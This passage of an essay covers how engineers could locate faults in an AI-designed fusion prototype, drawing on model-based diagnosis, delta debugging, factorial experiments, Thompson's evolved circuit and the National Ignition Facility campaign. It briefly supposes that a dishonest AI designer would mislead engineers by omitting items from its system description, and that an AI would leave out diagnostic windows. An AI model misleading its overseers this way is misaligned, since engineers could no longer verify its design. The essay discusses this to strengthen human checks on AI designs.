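A description of the fusion prototype could be just as modest. It might state that each power supply should send a certain current through its coil, that each coil should produce a magnetic field of a certain strength at certain points, that the heaters should put 20 megawatts into the fuel, and that the injectors should keep the deuterium and tritium in equal parts. (The numbers are invented, as before.) With this list, a technician could trace a weak field to one coil or its power supply without knowing why the designing AI gave the coils such strange shapes. Step 4 is therefore wrong as it stands, because people need to know what each part should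 do but not why the whole machine should reach a gain of 10.

This method is most useful for build faults. It extends to instrument and operating faults if the list of components includes the detectors and the operators' settings. A list of physical components can't reveal a design fault, because when the design is at fault, every part does what the specification asks. But de Kleer and Williams allow the "parts" to be anything that an expected result depends on, including a step in an inference or a scientific hypothesis. So the engineers could add entries such as "in a field of this shape, heat leaks out of the fuel at this rate". If the field matches the specification and the heat still leaks too fast, the conflict contains that entry and not the coils. The engineers would then have located a fault in the design, though they might still not know how to correct it.

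Writing this description has been a serious obstacle. Gupta, Abreu and colleagues, in *Automatic Systems Diagnosis Without Behavioral Models*, report that in industry the labor and expertise needed to describe how parts behave can cost more than the method saves. AI may remove much of that cost. *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (2025) used language models to build diagnostic models of a system automatically. The results could include invented or incomplete structures even after automatic checks, so the paper recommends that experts in the field review them.

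No such expert exists for the prototype. Physicists could check the entry for a coil against the drawings, but they might be unable to tell that an entry is missing. The designing AI is the obvious author of the description because it already has the list of parts and the reasons for them. If it writes the description, step 5 returns in a weaker form, because the engineers no longer need the AI to explain the failure but still rely on its account of the machine to find the fault.

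### A false description can give a confident answer

Suppose the designing AI made one mistake when it wrote the description of the circuit. According to the description, M1 multiplies A by C, but in the circuit as designed and built, M1's first input comes from B.

Every part works. M1 multiplies 2 by 2 and puts out X = 4. M2 and M3 each put out 6. The adders give F = 4 + 6 = 10 and G = 6 + 6 = 12. These readings are the same as before, so the engineers derive the same two conflicts and the same four minimal candidates. Following the entropy rule, they measure X, find that it is 4, and conclude that M1 must be faulty. They also measure Y and Z, and both are 6, as expected. With every point in the circuit measured, the method gives a 96% chance that M1 is the only faulty part, even though M1 works correctly.

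Nothing in the procedure warned them, and Reiter's Proposition 3.1 explains why. At least one candidate exists if and only if the description and the observations are consistent with each other. Consistency is easy to achieve, because the description restricts only the parts that are working, and almost any reading is possible if enough parts are declared abnormal. So getting an answer from the method is very weak evidence that the description is true.

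In *Defining and exploring properties in diagnostic systems*, Belard, Pencolé and Combacau distinguish the real system from the *believed system*, the description that people reason from. They call a result *certain* if it leaves only one possibility, and *valid* if the truth is among the possibilities it leaves, so a result can be certain without being valid. They prove that a true description always gives a valid result under Reiter's kind of reasoning, but no one can prove that a description is true, since observations can only show that it is false.

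A missed inference does less harm than a false statement in the description. De Kleer and Williams note that if their program misses an inference, it may overlook a conflict and keep too many candidates, but it will never eliminate the right one. A false statement in the description can eliminate the right candidate. In the example, all five parts work, but the engineers ruled that out as soon as F read 10.

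If the engineers doubt a line of the description, it is better to keep it and add it to the list of things that may be at fault than to delete it. Without the line about M1's first input, the description no longer implies that F should be 12, so the reading of 10 is no longer evidence of a fault. Let W be that line, "M1's first input comes from A." The conflicts become {A1, M1, M2, W} and {A1, A2, M1, M3, W}, so {W} joins the minimal candidates. When X reads 4, either M1 is faulty or W is false. If the engineers gave W a 1% chance of being false, the same chance they gave each part of being faulty, the two explanations are now equally likely. If they trusted the AI's description less and gave W a 10% chance, the odds are 11 to 1 that W is false. They can settle it by measuring the voltage at M1's first input, which will correspond to 2 if W is false and 3 if M1 is faulty.

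*A Theory of Meta-Diagnosis* (Belard, Pencolé and Combacau) develops this idea into a general theory of finding faults in the diagnostic system itself, whether in the description, the observations or the program. It warns that such faults occur in real applications, sometimes at enormous cost. Suspecting everything makes the search much larger. If the engineers may doubt each of the little circuit's ten connections into its parts, as well as the five parts themselves, the number of possible sets of faults rises from 32 to 32,768. They would probably do better to begin with the parts and turn to the description when something looks suspicious.

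The description may be wrong if the candidates need more and more faulty parts to explain the readings. In Reiter's example, someone measures Y in the original circuit and gets 5, a value that none of the four minimal candidates predicts. This rules out all four and leaves four new ones, each with three faulty parts. If each part has a 1% chance of being faulty, those four triple faults together had a probability of about four in a million before any readings. An engineer who thinks there is even a one in a thousand chance of a relevant mistake in the description should look for one.

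Knowing how parts fail also helps. De Kleer, Mackworth and Reiter (1990), in *Characterizing Diagnoses and Systems*, show that adding known failure modes to a description can rule out combinations of faults that would otherwise be possible. The same knowledge makes a false description easier to catch. Suppose that any broken part in the circuit could only put out zero. Then X and Y would each have to be 6 or 0, and F could only be 12, 6 or 0. A reading of 10 would leave no candidate, so the engineers would know that either the description or their meter was wrong. But people learn how parts fail by watching many of them fail, and a part that an AI has just invented has no such history.

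### Testing the description piece by piece

A description is easier to check than an explanation of the failure, because it consists of many small claims that people can test separately. They can put M1 on a bench, feed it 3 and 2, and see whether it puts out 6, and they can trace its wires. In the example with the false description, the bench test would show that M1 works, contrary to the 96%, and tracing the wires would show that its first input comes from B. The output of 10 was correct, and the description's prediction of 12 was wrong. For the prototype, engineers can run a current through a coil and map its field, fire a heater into a dummy load, or check a detector against a neutron source of known strength. People know enough about coils, heaters and detectors in general to run these tests.

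A dishonest AI designer would risk being caught if it lied in an entry that someone can test in an afternoon. Leaving something out would be a safer way to mislead people, and honest mistakes are also likely to be omissions.

Belard and colleagues show how an incomplete description can lead to a wrong diagnosis. In their example, two resistors divide a voltage. On a September morning, John puts in 9 volts and gets 6 out. On a December night, he puts in 9 volts and gets 5. His description contains only the two resistors, so he concludes that at least one has broken. Both still work, but their resistance depends on temperature, which his description leaves out. Engineers would make the same mistake with a fusion machine whose vessel walls are dirty if their description left out the walls.

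Most diagnostic methods also leave out the connections between parts, according to de Kleer's *Modeling when Connections are the Problem*. Those that include them usually allow for a broken connection but not for an accidental one, such as a short circuit or a leak between pipes. Reiter acknowledges the same limit. Reiter's theory needs a fixed list of the components that can fail, and such a list doesn't include an accidental bridge between two wires.

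Testing each part on the bench does not help when every part meets its specification and the fault appears only when the parts work together. Kuhn and de Kleer, in *Diagnosis with Incomplete Models*, analyze a circuit of this kind, with three logic gates in a row. For certain inputs, it should output 0 but outputs 1. All three gates pass when tested separately. Standard diagnosis then reaches a contradiction, because the wrong output implies that at least one gate is faulty, while the tests imply that none is. A possible cause is that two gates are slightly slow, though within their specifications, and their combined delay makes the signal arrive too late.

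The paper cites the Mars Polar Lander as a real case. When one of the spacecraft's legs unfolded, the movement most likely caused a brief spike in the signal from a sensor meant to detect the ground. The software treated the spike as a landing and shut off the engines about 40 meters up. Separate bench tests of the leg and the sensor would have shown only that the leg unfolds and the sensor responds to a jolt.

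Kuhn and de Kleer resolve this by letting a group of parts count as a possible fault, but only after the engineers have cleared each part individually. For the three gates, this replaces the contradiction with three candidates: the first and second gates together, the first and third, or the second and third. This is useful because engineers then know to test the parts in combination, but they still learn very little about what passes between the two parts. The number of combinations also soon becomes unmanageable, since a machine with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs.

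Still, the contradiction is useful, because the engineers can see from it that something is missing from the description, even though they don't understand the design. In the earlier case, when the description gave the wrong source for M1's input, they had a definite answer and no reason to doubt it.

### From circuits to a plasma

Hamscher and Davis (1987), in *Issues in Model Based Troubleshooting*, judged that researchers had largely solved troubleshooting for simple, static devices. They still had difficulty with devices that change over time, are complicated, or have parts that fail in ways nobody thought to include, and a fusion prototype fits all three descriptions.

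De Kleer and Williams list what their method takes for granted, and most of it suits a circuit better than a plasma, which is what fusion fuel becomes when it is hot enough for its atoms to come apart:

- *Measuring does not disturb the device.* A metal probe pushed into a plasma cools and contaminates it. Lasers can measure the temperature without touching the fuel, but only where the vessel has windows for them.
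- *A quantity keeps its value once someone has measured it.* This excludes intermittent faults and parts with memory. Vessel walls have a sort of memory, because they soak up fuel in one run and release it in the next.
- *Parts fail independently.* A sudden loss of the plasma can damage several parts at once.
- *All measurements cost the same.* Reading a log takes minutes, and opening the vessel may take weeks. Engineers would want to weigh the expected information against the price.

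The readings also have to be precise enough to show whether they conflict with the predicted values. In a circuit that handles whole numbers, a reading of 10 clearly conflicts with a prediction of 12. If a plasma should be at 150 million degrees and the instruments read 135 million, give or take 15 million (invented figures), it is unclear whether there is a conflict. Earlier diagnostic programs tried to handle imprecise values, and de Kleer and Williams report that doing so makes the reasoning very difficult.

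Because of self-heating, a shortfall in the prototype's fusion power also cools the fuel, so nearly every reading will differ from its planned value, whereas a wrong value at F in the circuit has no effect on X. The engineers therefore can't just compare readings with the plan. They have to work out what the temperature should be with the 28 megawatts of heating the fuel actually received, not the 60 the AI planned for. This requires a description that also holds when the machine performs badly.

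The deepest difficulty is that a plasma doesn't divide into parts. The computer scientist Kenneth Forbus met a milder version of this problem in steam plants. Describing a machine part by part had worked very well for electronics, but it seemed unnatural for steam plants because engineers explain them through physical processes that cross the boundaries between parts. In a plasma, heat leaks outward through turbulence that depends on the field from all the coils, on the heating, and on the fuel's own temperature and density, so no one can remove the turbulence and test it separately.

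The engineers could list the whole plasma as one component that should release 200 megawatts with a given field, heating and fuel. If they then ruled out every coil, heater, injector and detector, only the plasma would be left. That diagnosis would be correct, but it wouldn't help anyone repair the machine. To get further, they would have to split the entry into smaller claims about how fast heat escapes, how pure the fuel stays and how steady the plasma is, each with a value that someone can measure. Suppose the AI's description said heat would take three seconds to escape from the fuel, and the engineers measured one second (these figures are also invented). They would then know which claim had failed, but not whether the AI had chosen a bad shape for the field or used a bad theory of turbulence, which would need different repairs.

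## Locating the fault without a model of the design

When a lamp won't light, most people change the bulb. They don't need a description of the circuit, and if the new bulb lights, they have both found and repaired the fault. Engineers use similar methods on much larger machines, and some of these require hardly any knowledge of how the parts work together. Engineers make up for the missing knowledge with experiments, so a method that is quick when a test takes a second may be impractical when a test takes a week.

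### Swapping and halving

To swap parts, engineers need a spare for each suspect part and good reason to believe that the spare works. They replace one part, run the machine again, and go on to the next part if the failure persists. If one of 64 modules is faulty, finding it takes about 32 tests on average and 63 at worst.

Swapping parts can fail to fix the machine for several reasons. A power supply that puts out too much voltage will burn out each new part too. If two modules are faulty, replacing only one does not fix the machine, so engineers who put the old module back each time will wrongly clear both. They can avoid this by leaving the new parts in until the machine works. An AI's design adds a worse problem, because the shape of a part may itself be wrong. A spare coil wound to the same drawing has the same shape, so swapping coils would not raise the gain.

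Halving needs far fewer tests. The engineers replace 32 of the 64 modules. If the failure disappears, the fault was in one of the modules they removed. Otherwise, it is in one of the 32 that stayed. Either way, the first test leaves 32 candidates, and the next five leave 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so six tests are enough. A million parts would take 20. If some parts are more likely to fail than others, the engineers should divide them into two groups that are equally likely to contain the fault, even if the groups differ in size, much as the entropy rule does for measurements.

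When modules form a chain, each passing its output to the next, investigators can check the signal halfway along instead of swapping in spares. They must know what a good signal looks like at that point, which is a small part of a system description.

### When two modules fail only together

If one of the 64 modules causes the failure by itself, six tests are enough to find it. But two modules may each work and still fail in combination, like the slightly slow logic gates in Kuhn and de Kleer's circuit. There are 64 × 63 ÷ 2 = 2,016 pairs of modules, and engineers who take modules out and test them two at a time on a bench may have to try nearly every pair. If they instead run each half of the machine separately, there is a 51% chance (32 ÷ 63) that the two modules are in different halves, in which case both halves work and the test doesn't locate the fault.

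With a complete set of good spares, the engineers need at most 12 tests. The failure disappears whenever they replace a group that contains at least one of the two modules, so they can find one of them in six tests by halving the number of suspect modules each time. They then put that module back and search the other 63 in the same way, which takes at most six more tests.

By the end of the first six tests, replacing one module has fixed the machine, so investigators may throw the old module away as broken without realizing that they need a second search. If the old module works on the bench, they should suspect that another module also contributes to the failure.

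### Delta debugging

Often a test of half a machine gives no answer, because half a machine does not run. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, developed a method for software that allows for this, which they call delta debugging. It starts from a run that fails, a run that works, and a list of the differences between them. Each test may pass, fail in the original way, or give an unclear result. The steps are:

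1. Divide the differences into two groups, and apply each group by itself to the working run.
2. If one group is enough to cause the failure, keep only that group and return to step 1.
3. If not, apply everything except one group. If the failure still occurs, discard the group that was left out and continue with the rest.
4. If that doesn't help either, divide the differences into twice as many groups and try again.
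5. Stop when each group is a single difference and leaving out any one of them makes the failure disappear.

Zeller and Hildebrandt tried this on Mozilla, a web browser that crashed when someone printed a certain page. The recording of the crash contained 95 user actions, and the page was 896 lines long. After 82 automatic runs, three actions were left: opening the print dialog, pressing the mouse button on "Print" and releasing it. Another 57 runs cut the page to one line, which held a selection menu. The whole search took 35 minutes on a single PC and required no knowledge of how Mozilla prints.

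The number of tests depends heavily on how often the result is unclear. With *n* differences, delta debugging takes at most 2 log₂ *n* tests in the best case and *n*² + 3*n* in the worst. Suppose that each test of the fusion prototype takes a week, which is an invented figure and probably an optimistic one:

| Search among 64 modules or differences | Most tests needed | Time at one test a week |
|---|---|---|
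| One faulty module, halving | 6 | 6 weeks |
| One faulty module, swapping one at a time | 63 | 14 months |
| Two modules that fail only together, halving twice with good spares | 12 | 12 weeks |
| Two modules that fail only together, trying every pair | 2,016 | 39 years |
| Delta debugging, best case | 12 | 12 weeks |
| Delta debugging, worst case | 4,288 | 82 years |

Engineers can find a fault in fewer tests if they shrink the failing case and also build up the working case until the two differ by very little. *Why does my program fail?* (Zeller, 2002) compares this method with shrinking alone, using a short program that crashed a compiler (software that translates code into instructions for the machine). Shrinking the program as far as possible took 857 tests. Isolating a difference between a program that crashed the compiler and one that didn't took 19 tests and about two seconds. The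 difference was "+ 0.0", an instruction to add zero to a number, which appeared only in the program that crashed the compiler. Zeller then compared the compiler's memory in the two runs. At one point 871 variables differed, and a similar search found the one that led to the crash.

Few machines allow this much access. Zeller and Hildebrandt illustrate their method with an airplane that crashes just after takeoff. Investigators could repeat the flight without the passenger seats, then without the coffee machine, to see whether the plane still crashes, but they could reasonably do this only in a simulator. Zeller makes the same point about diagnosis in general, saying that people use models because measurements and experiments are expensive.

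The prototype's settings are easier to change than its parts. Suppose an early run at low power matched the prediction, the full-power run did not, and the two differed in 16 settings (an invented number, like the other figures for the prototype). In the best case, engineers could find the setting responsible in eight runs. But many runs that combined settings from the two would give unclear results, because a fuel density that suits full power may make the plasma collapse at low power.

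The engineers would also have to check that they were still seeing the same failure. Zeller and Hildebrandt noticed that a shortened input could crash a program in a different way from the original, so they repeated some searches and counted only crashes at the original place in the code. A gain of 2 is a poor way to recognize a failure, since many things can lower the gain. The engineers would need something more specific, such as how the temperature falls from the center of the plasma to its edge.

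### Changing several settings at once

Because gain is a number, engineers can learn from a change that raises it only part of the way to 10. In a factorial experiment, they choose a few settings, give each two values, and run every combination. They need to know which settings they can safely change, but not how those settings affect the plasma.

Suppose they try re-aiming the heater beams, cleaning the vessel wall and making the magnetic field slightly stronger. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 runs, with these invented results:

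| Heater beams | Vessel wall | Gain with planned field | Gain with stronger field |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | Not cleaned | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Re-aimed | Not cleaned | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| As planned | Cleaned | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Re-aimed | Cleaned | 6.0 | 6.1 |

Engineers who changed one thing at a time would have seen gains of 2.1, 2.2 and 1.9, and would probably have given up on all three ideas. The full table shows that re-aiming the beams helps a lot once the wall is clean.

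The experiment also needs few runs, because every comparison uses all eight. To judge the field, engineers compare the average of the four runs in one column with the average of the four in the other (3.1 and 3.0, so the field hardly matters). They can then split the same eight runs by beam or by wall. If they changed one setting at a time, they would need 16 runs to get averages of four for every comparison. They should do the runs in random order where they can, so that a slow drift in the machine is not mistaken for the effect of a setting.

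Each extra setting doubles the number of runs needed to test every combination. Ten settings take 1,024 runs, and 64 would take about 18 billion billion. Engineers can instead run a well-chosen fraction of the combinations. For seven settings, a full test takes 128 runs, but eight are enough to estimate each setting's effect. However, each estimate also includes the joint effects of three pairs of settings. If an estimate is large, the engineers need more runs to find out whether the setting or one of the pairs is responsible.

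The experiment can only reveal the effects of things that people thought of varying and could vary. They can't change the shape of a finished magnet coil between runs, for example. Even if a setting raises the gain, it may be compensating for a fault somewhere else.

### What can stand in for a working copy

Swapping parts and delta debugging both need a working example to compare with the failed one, and Zeller lists a working run among the requirements. A garage can borrow a part from another car of the same model, but a first prototype has no second machine of the same design, so its engineers have to find substitutes for a working example.

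Duplicate parts inside the machine are probably the best substitute for a model of the design. If coils 3 and 8 have identical power supplies and the field at coil 3 is weak, the engineers can swap the supplies. If the weak field moves to coil 8, the supply is at fault, and if it stays at coil 3, they should look at the coil and its wiring. They don't need to know that either supply is good. Swapping fails if every supply has the same flaw, because it then changes nothing.

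For other parts, engineers can use a reference from outside the machine. They can replace a detector with one that another laboratory has used for years, or connect a heater to a test load. An earlier run of the same machine can also serve as a reference, as in the low-power example. A simulation gives an expected reading for any part, but it may contain the same mistake as the design.

These substitutes work well for build faults and reasonably well for instrument and operating faults. For a design fault, the reference would have to be a machine of this kind that reaches a gain of 10, and none exists. The closest thing is the prototype itself under easier conditions. If it matches its predictions up to half power and then falls short of them, the engineers can look for whatever changes at half power, even without a theory of what that might be.

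### Sensors have to be there before the failure

Engineers cannot swap a coil welded into the vessel, or check a signal where there is no place to attach a meter. It may be too late to add one after the failure, because cutting a new window into the vessel changes the machine they are trying to diagnose, and neutrons from earlier runs will have made parts of it radioactive.

The choice of sensors also limits which faults engineers can tell apart. They can't distinguish two faults that would give the same readings on every sensor in every test they can run. Take one magnet coil with three possible faults. Its power supply may deliver too little current, a short circuit may let the current skip part of the winding, or one of the probes measuring the field may read too low.

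| Fault | Current meter | Field probe 1 | Field probe 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak power supply | Low | Low | Low |
| Short circuit in the coil | Normal | Low | Low |
| Bad probe 1 | Normal | Low | Normal |

The three faults look the same with probe 1 alone. Adding the current meter distinguishes the weak supply from the other two. The engineers also need probe 2 to tell the short circuit from the bad probe, unless they can reach probe 1 and replace it. Six sensors that read only "normal" or "low" can show at most 2⁶ = 64 patterns, so telling 64 faults apart takes at least six of them. In a real machine, many faults would share a pattern.

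When two faults produce the same readings, engineers can't tell which one to repair. If the designing AI blames one of them, the engineers also can't check whether it was the other, so they would have to accept the diagnosis on trust.

People can require an AI to include sensors and make parts accessible without understanding its design. Before the prototype is built, they could require a current meter on every power supply and heaters that technicians can remove within two days. They could also ask for a table like the one above, covering every fault on an agreed list, with no two rows alike. They can check for identical rows without knowing any plasma physics. Engineers can test some rows during assembly, for instance by turning down one supply and watching the meters. The list will not include faults nobody thought of, but the extra sensors may help with those too.

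A window in the vessel takes up space that the AI might have used for a coil, so the predicted gain might drop from 10 to 9. If the AI optimizes only for gain, it will probably leave the window out. For a first machine, which is quite likely to fail, a much better chance of finding the fault seems worth a slightly lower predicted gain.

### An evolved circuit that nobody understood

Computer chips are especially hard to look inside. Layzell (1998) writes that test equipment can reach only a small region of the reconfigurable chips on which researchers were evolving circuits, and presents a purpose-built test platform instead in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*. One of those evolved circuits has become the standard example of a working design that nobody understands.

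*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Adrian Thompson, 1997) describes the experiment, in which a circuit had to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. Its output had to settle at 5 volts for one tone and at zero for the other. The circuit could use a 10-by-10 corner of the chip, where each of the 100 cells could perform a simple logical operation and pass signals to its neighbors. Many people thought the task was impossible. The circuit had no clock to time the waves with, and each cell reacted about 100,000 times faster than the tones varied.

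A computer program started with 50 random configurations and tested each on the real chip. It favored the better ones, combined them and made small random changes. None of the first 50 could do the task at all. After about 4,100 rounds, the best circuit had no visible errors, and Thompson let the program continue to 5,000. The run took two to three weeks.

To find out which cells the circuit used, Thompson first traced the wiring. Only about half of the cells and wires had any path to the output. He then used a search that needed no wiring diagram. A program picked a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1, and measured how well the circuit performed. If the circuit performed worse, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the cell fixed. It then picked another cell. This search is much like delta debugging on a working machine, since it removes whatever it can without changing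 the result. It showed that the circuit needed only 32 cells.

Some of those 32 cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson held their outputs constant. It got much worse with one of them, although no other cell used that cell's output. Thompson suggested that such cells might affect their neighbors through the shared power supply or electromagnetic fields.

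An engineer working from a list of parts and connections would have immediately ruled out these cells. The search found them because it didn't rely on any assumptions about how one cell could influence another. This is a strong reason to try such methods on an unfamiliar design, even when a description of the system is available.

The search could also miss cells whose individual effects were small. Holding certain cells in one corner constant had so little effect that the program did not detect it, but once all of them were held constant, the circuit was clearly worse. To catch the difference, Thompson had to watch the output on an oscilloscope for minutes at a time. The fusion prototype could have the same problem. In an invented example that leaves out self-heating, twenty separate flaws that each reduced the gain by 8% would together bring it from 10 down to about 1.9, and correcting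 any one of them would raise it only to about 2.1. Engineers who corrected one flaw at a time could easily conclude that each one was harmless.

Swapping parts would also have been misleading. When Thompson moved the circuit to another region of the same chip, where the cells were nominally identical, its performance fell by about 7%. A different circuit from the same final population worked almost perfectly there. So a part that works in one place may not work in another if the design relies on properties not shown in any drawing. One such property was temperature. When Thompson warmed the chip with a 60-watt bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows, the circuit began to make errors outside the 10-degree range in which it had evolved.

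Researchers later worked out that the unconnected cells adjust small delays in the signals that pass beside them. They also learned how most of the circuit turned an initial difference into a steady output, but not what physical effect first recorded the length of a pulse. Neither a simulation nor a version made from separate chips reproduced the behavior. The researchers could identify the 32 cells that mattered but could not fully explain why the circuit worked.

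### Knowing the place without knowing the reason

Parnin and Orso reported in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011) that people can be shown the exact location of a fault and still not see what is wrong. They asked 34 graduate students to find one bug in a Tetris game and another in a program that reads structured text. For at least one of the two tasks, each student had a tool that ranked lines of code by how suspicious they were, based on which lines had run in failed tests and which in successful ones.

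Parnin and Orso had usable records for ten students who clicked on the faulty line. Only one stopped using the tool then. The other nine kept using it for another ten minutes on average. Many students said they wanted to know why a line was on the list and what values the program's variables had when it ran.

Students were also no faster when Parnin and Orso moved the faulty line in the text-reading program from 83rd place in the ranking to 16th. The tool did help the strongest students on Tetris, where they took just under 9 minutes with it and about 14½ without it, but it gave no measurable advantage on the harder program. Several students who did not have the tool stopped the Tetris failure without correcting the fault that caused it.

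This was a small study of students with two bugs in code they had never seen, and an AI agent could now probably fix both bugs by itself. But engineers with an AI-designed prototype would also be working on something unfamiliar, and being told "the fault is in coil 7" might help them no more than the highlighted line helped those nine students. They can rebuild coil 7 if it differs from its drawing, but if it matches, they still have to find out what its shape was supposed to do.

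Investigators could ask the AI that designed the machine, but relying on AI can make people worse at finding faults themselves. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 52 programmers. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with a programming library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz about the library without AI.

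The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 and was not significantly faster. That gap is about 15% of the total, although the paper gives it as 17%, and Anthropic reports averages of 50% and 67%. The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which asked people to find errors in code and explain their causes. Shen and Tamkin had not planned that comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall score. They suggest, plausibly, that people without the assistant got more practice because they ran into more errors and had to solve them alone.

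A quiz taken after about 25 minutes' work is weak evidence about fusion engineers who spend years with a machine, but it does suggest that an AI that handles all routine troubleshooting could leave people less able to judge its account of a serious failure. How people used the assistant also seems to have affected their scores. The four who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code averaged 24% on the quiz, while the seven who asked only about concepts and dealt with their errors themselves averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose how to use the AI, so the seven may have scored higher because they were better programmers.

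## How long it took to explain real fusion machines that fell short

Physicists have already had to work out why large fusion machines performed worse than predicted. Two of the best documented cases are the National Ignition Facility in California and Wendelstein 7-X in Germany. Their designers understood the machines, had good instruments and worked in large teams, so the years they needed give some idea of how hard diagnosis is under favorable conditions.

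### What the ignition campaign predicted

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) is a giant laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Its 192 beams heat the inside of a metal cylinder about a centimeter long, called a hohlraum. The hot wall gives off X-rays, which crush a two-millimeter fuel capsule like the ones the laboratory's AI agents now design. NIF's physicists report *target gain*, the fusion energy released divided by the laser energy delivered. This is a stricter measure than Q, because only a small part of the laser energy reaches the fuel.

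NIF opened in 2009, and its first campaign had until September 2012 to reach ignition, the point at which the fuel heats itself faster than it loses heat. According to *Review of the National Ignition Campaign 2009-2012*, the new facility lacked almost all the instruments the experiments needed. Installing and testing equipment took about half of the three years.

Crandall (2012), in *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign*, summarized outside physicists' views for the US Department of Energy. The best simulation codes had predicted that the capsules would ignite or at least heat themselves substantially, but neither had happened. Livermore tracked its progress with a score that combined the number of neutrons with the compression of the fuel. Lindl, Moses and colleagues (2012) explain in *Status and Plans of the National Ignition Campaign* that a shot that scored 1 would have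 an even chance of releasing more than a megajoule. The best shots scored 0.1. The reviewers thought ignition by the end of 2012 was "highly unlikely", and it did not happen by then.

They praised the laser, the instruments and the operators, and concluded that the targets were not behaving as the codes predicted. Nobody had been able to test those codes under NIF's conditions, since earlier lasers delivered about a hundredth of the energy. When a simulated capsule moved differently from a real one, the team adjusted the strength of the simulated X-rays until the two agreed. Crandall reports adjustments of up to 60%. The adjustments shrank to about 20% once physicists had better data on how the capsule's plastic responds to pressure, which means that much of the original adjustment had been compensating for inaccurate data on the plastic. Even with the adjustments, simulations of a perfectly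 round implosion gave three to five times the measured yield.

Physicists came to suspect four kinds of trouble:

- *Uneven compression.* If the X-rays push harder on some sides than on others, part of the shell's energy moves fuel around instead of heating it.
- *Mixing.* Small bumps on the capsule grow as it implodes and can carry plastic into the hot center, which then radiates its heat away.
- *The support film and the fill tube.* A plastic film 110 nanometers thick, which physicists call the tent, held the capsule in place, and fuel entered through a tube about 10 micrometers wide. Both disturb the capsule's surface.
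- *Laser-plasma effects.* Gas in the hohlraum turns into plasma, which scatters some of the laser light back out and passes energy from one beam to another.

Crandall's summary mentions the fill tube but not the support film, which turned out to be one of the biggest causes of the shortfall. The machine's designers had known about the film all along but had underestimated its effect.

### Experiments that separated the causes

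The clearest clue in 2012 was a sudden drop in yield when the team drove capsules faster. The drop came once X-rays had burned away all but about 0.4 milligrams of the plastic shell, but the design had assumed 0.28 milligrams would be enough to prevent mixing. Lindl and colleagues offered three explanations: an unmeasured source of bumps, bumps that grew faster than the codes predicted, or thin patches in the fuel that let the plastic through. They were developing experiments to test all three.

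A rival explanation required no mixing. *Numerical Modeling of the Sensitivity of X-Ray Driven Implosions to Low-Mode Flux* (2012) simulated capsules under uneven X-rays and found that unevenness alone could waste much of the shell's energy. The unevenness could also be hard to recognize, because one kind of distortion in the shell could look like another in an X-ray image of the hot center. The paper stressed that these simulations were not conclusive evidence about the real capsules.

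The warning about images was justified. In May 2012 Livermore reported that the hot center met the design's requirement for symmetry, although neutron measurements suggested that the cold fuel around it was thicker at the poles. Later simulations showed how both could be true. The shell was elongated, but the film had cut into it near both poles and clipped the ends off the hot center. The film's effect therefore hid the elongation, as the drifting clock partly hid the loose fiber at OPERA.

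The team X-rayed the shell as it imploded. The images in *Progress and challenges in x-ray drive ICF on the NIF* (Edwards, 2014) show a lopsided shell with a large scar from the support film. In other experiments, physicists made capsules with ripples of known size and measured how fast the ripples grew. The growth largely matched the codes, which counted against the idea that bumps grew faster than predicted and made an unmeasured source of bumps more likely.

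The team also tried a different laser pulse, the "high foot", which heats the capsule more strongly at the start. This makes the implosion more stable but compresses the fuel less, with the capsule's radius shrinking about 35-fold instead of 45-fold. According to Edwards, the goal was an implosion that people understood and that performed close to simulations. The high foot gave up some theoretical performance, but the real yield rose from about 2.5 kilojoules in the original campaign to about 25 (Hurricane, 2023). Fusion engineers could ask an AI designer to make the same trade.

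### How the faults combined

In *Three-dimensional simulations of low foot and high foot implosion experiments* (2016), Clark, Weber and colleagues worked out how much each fault had reduced the performance of a shot from March 2012. They simulated a perfect implosion, added one fault at a time, and then added all of them together. Most of the simulations were two-dimensional, so they treated the implosion as identical all the way around its axis.

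| Faults included | Neutrons, in trillions | Reduction from a perfect implosion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33,000 | |
| Rough surfaces only | about 6,600 | 5 times |
| Uneven X-rays only | 3,900 | 8 times |
| Support film only | 2,200 | 15 times |
| All faults, two dimensions | 1,100 | 30 times |
| All faults, three dimensions | 600 | about 50 times |
| The real shot | 420 | about 80 times |

No single fault accounts for the shortfall. The combined loss is smaller than the 600-fold loss that multiplying the faults' separate effects would give (5 × 8 × 15), because once one fault has damaged the hot center, the next does less further damage.

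This makes a repair look disappointing. In these two-dimensional simulations, the yield is 1,100 trillion neutrons with all the faults present, and uneven X-rays alone hold it to 3,900 trillion. Removing the film could therefore raise the yield by at most a factor of 3.5, unless some of the faults partly cancel. The film alone cuts the yield by a factor of 15, so an engineer might expect to regain that much by removing it. If they got a factor of 3 instead, they might wrongly decide that the film had never been the main problem.

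The simulations also explained why the yield fell by more than two-thirds from one shot to another when the team raised the laser power from 320 to 370 terawatts in April 2012. In the simulation of the higher-power shot, the film's scar cut through the shell and dragged about 500 nanograms of plastic into the center, close to the amount physicists had inferred from measurements.

Clark and colleagues say this isn't proof. Their code could not blend plastic and fuel during the implosion, so they had to put the contamination into the fuel at the start to get a realistic yield. The agreement in yield is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. They say proof would require repeated experiments with weaker X-rays or a less disruptive film.

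A later series of four shots came close to this. The team shaped the laser pulse to suppress the growth of bumps while keeping the compression high. The mark left by the film nearly vanished from the X-ray images, and the yield rose by a factor of 3 to 10 over comparable earlier shots. Since the compression stayed high, the improvement had to come from something else, and bump growth was the obvious candidate. I put more weight on these shots than on the matching simulations, because the team changed the suspected cause and the result changed too.

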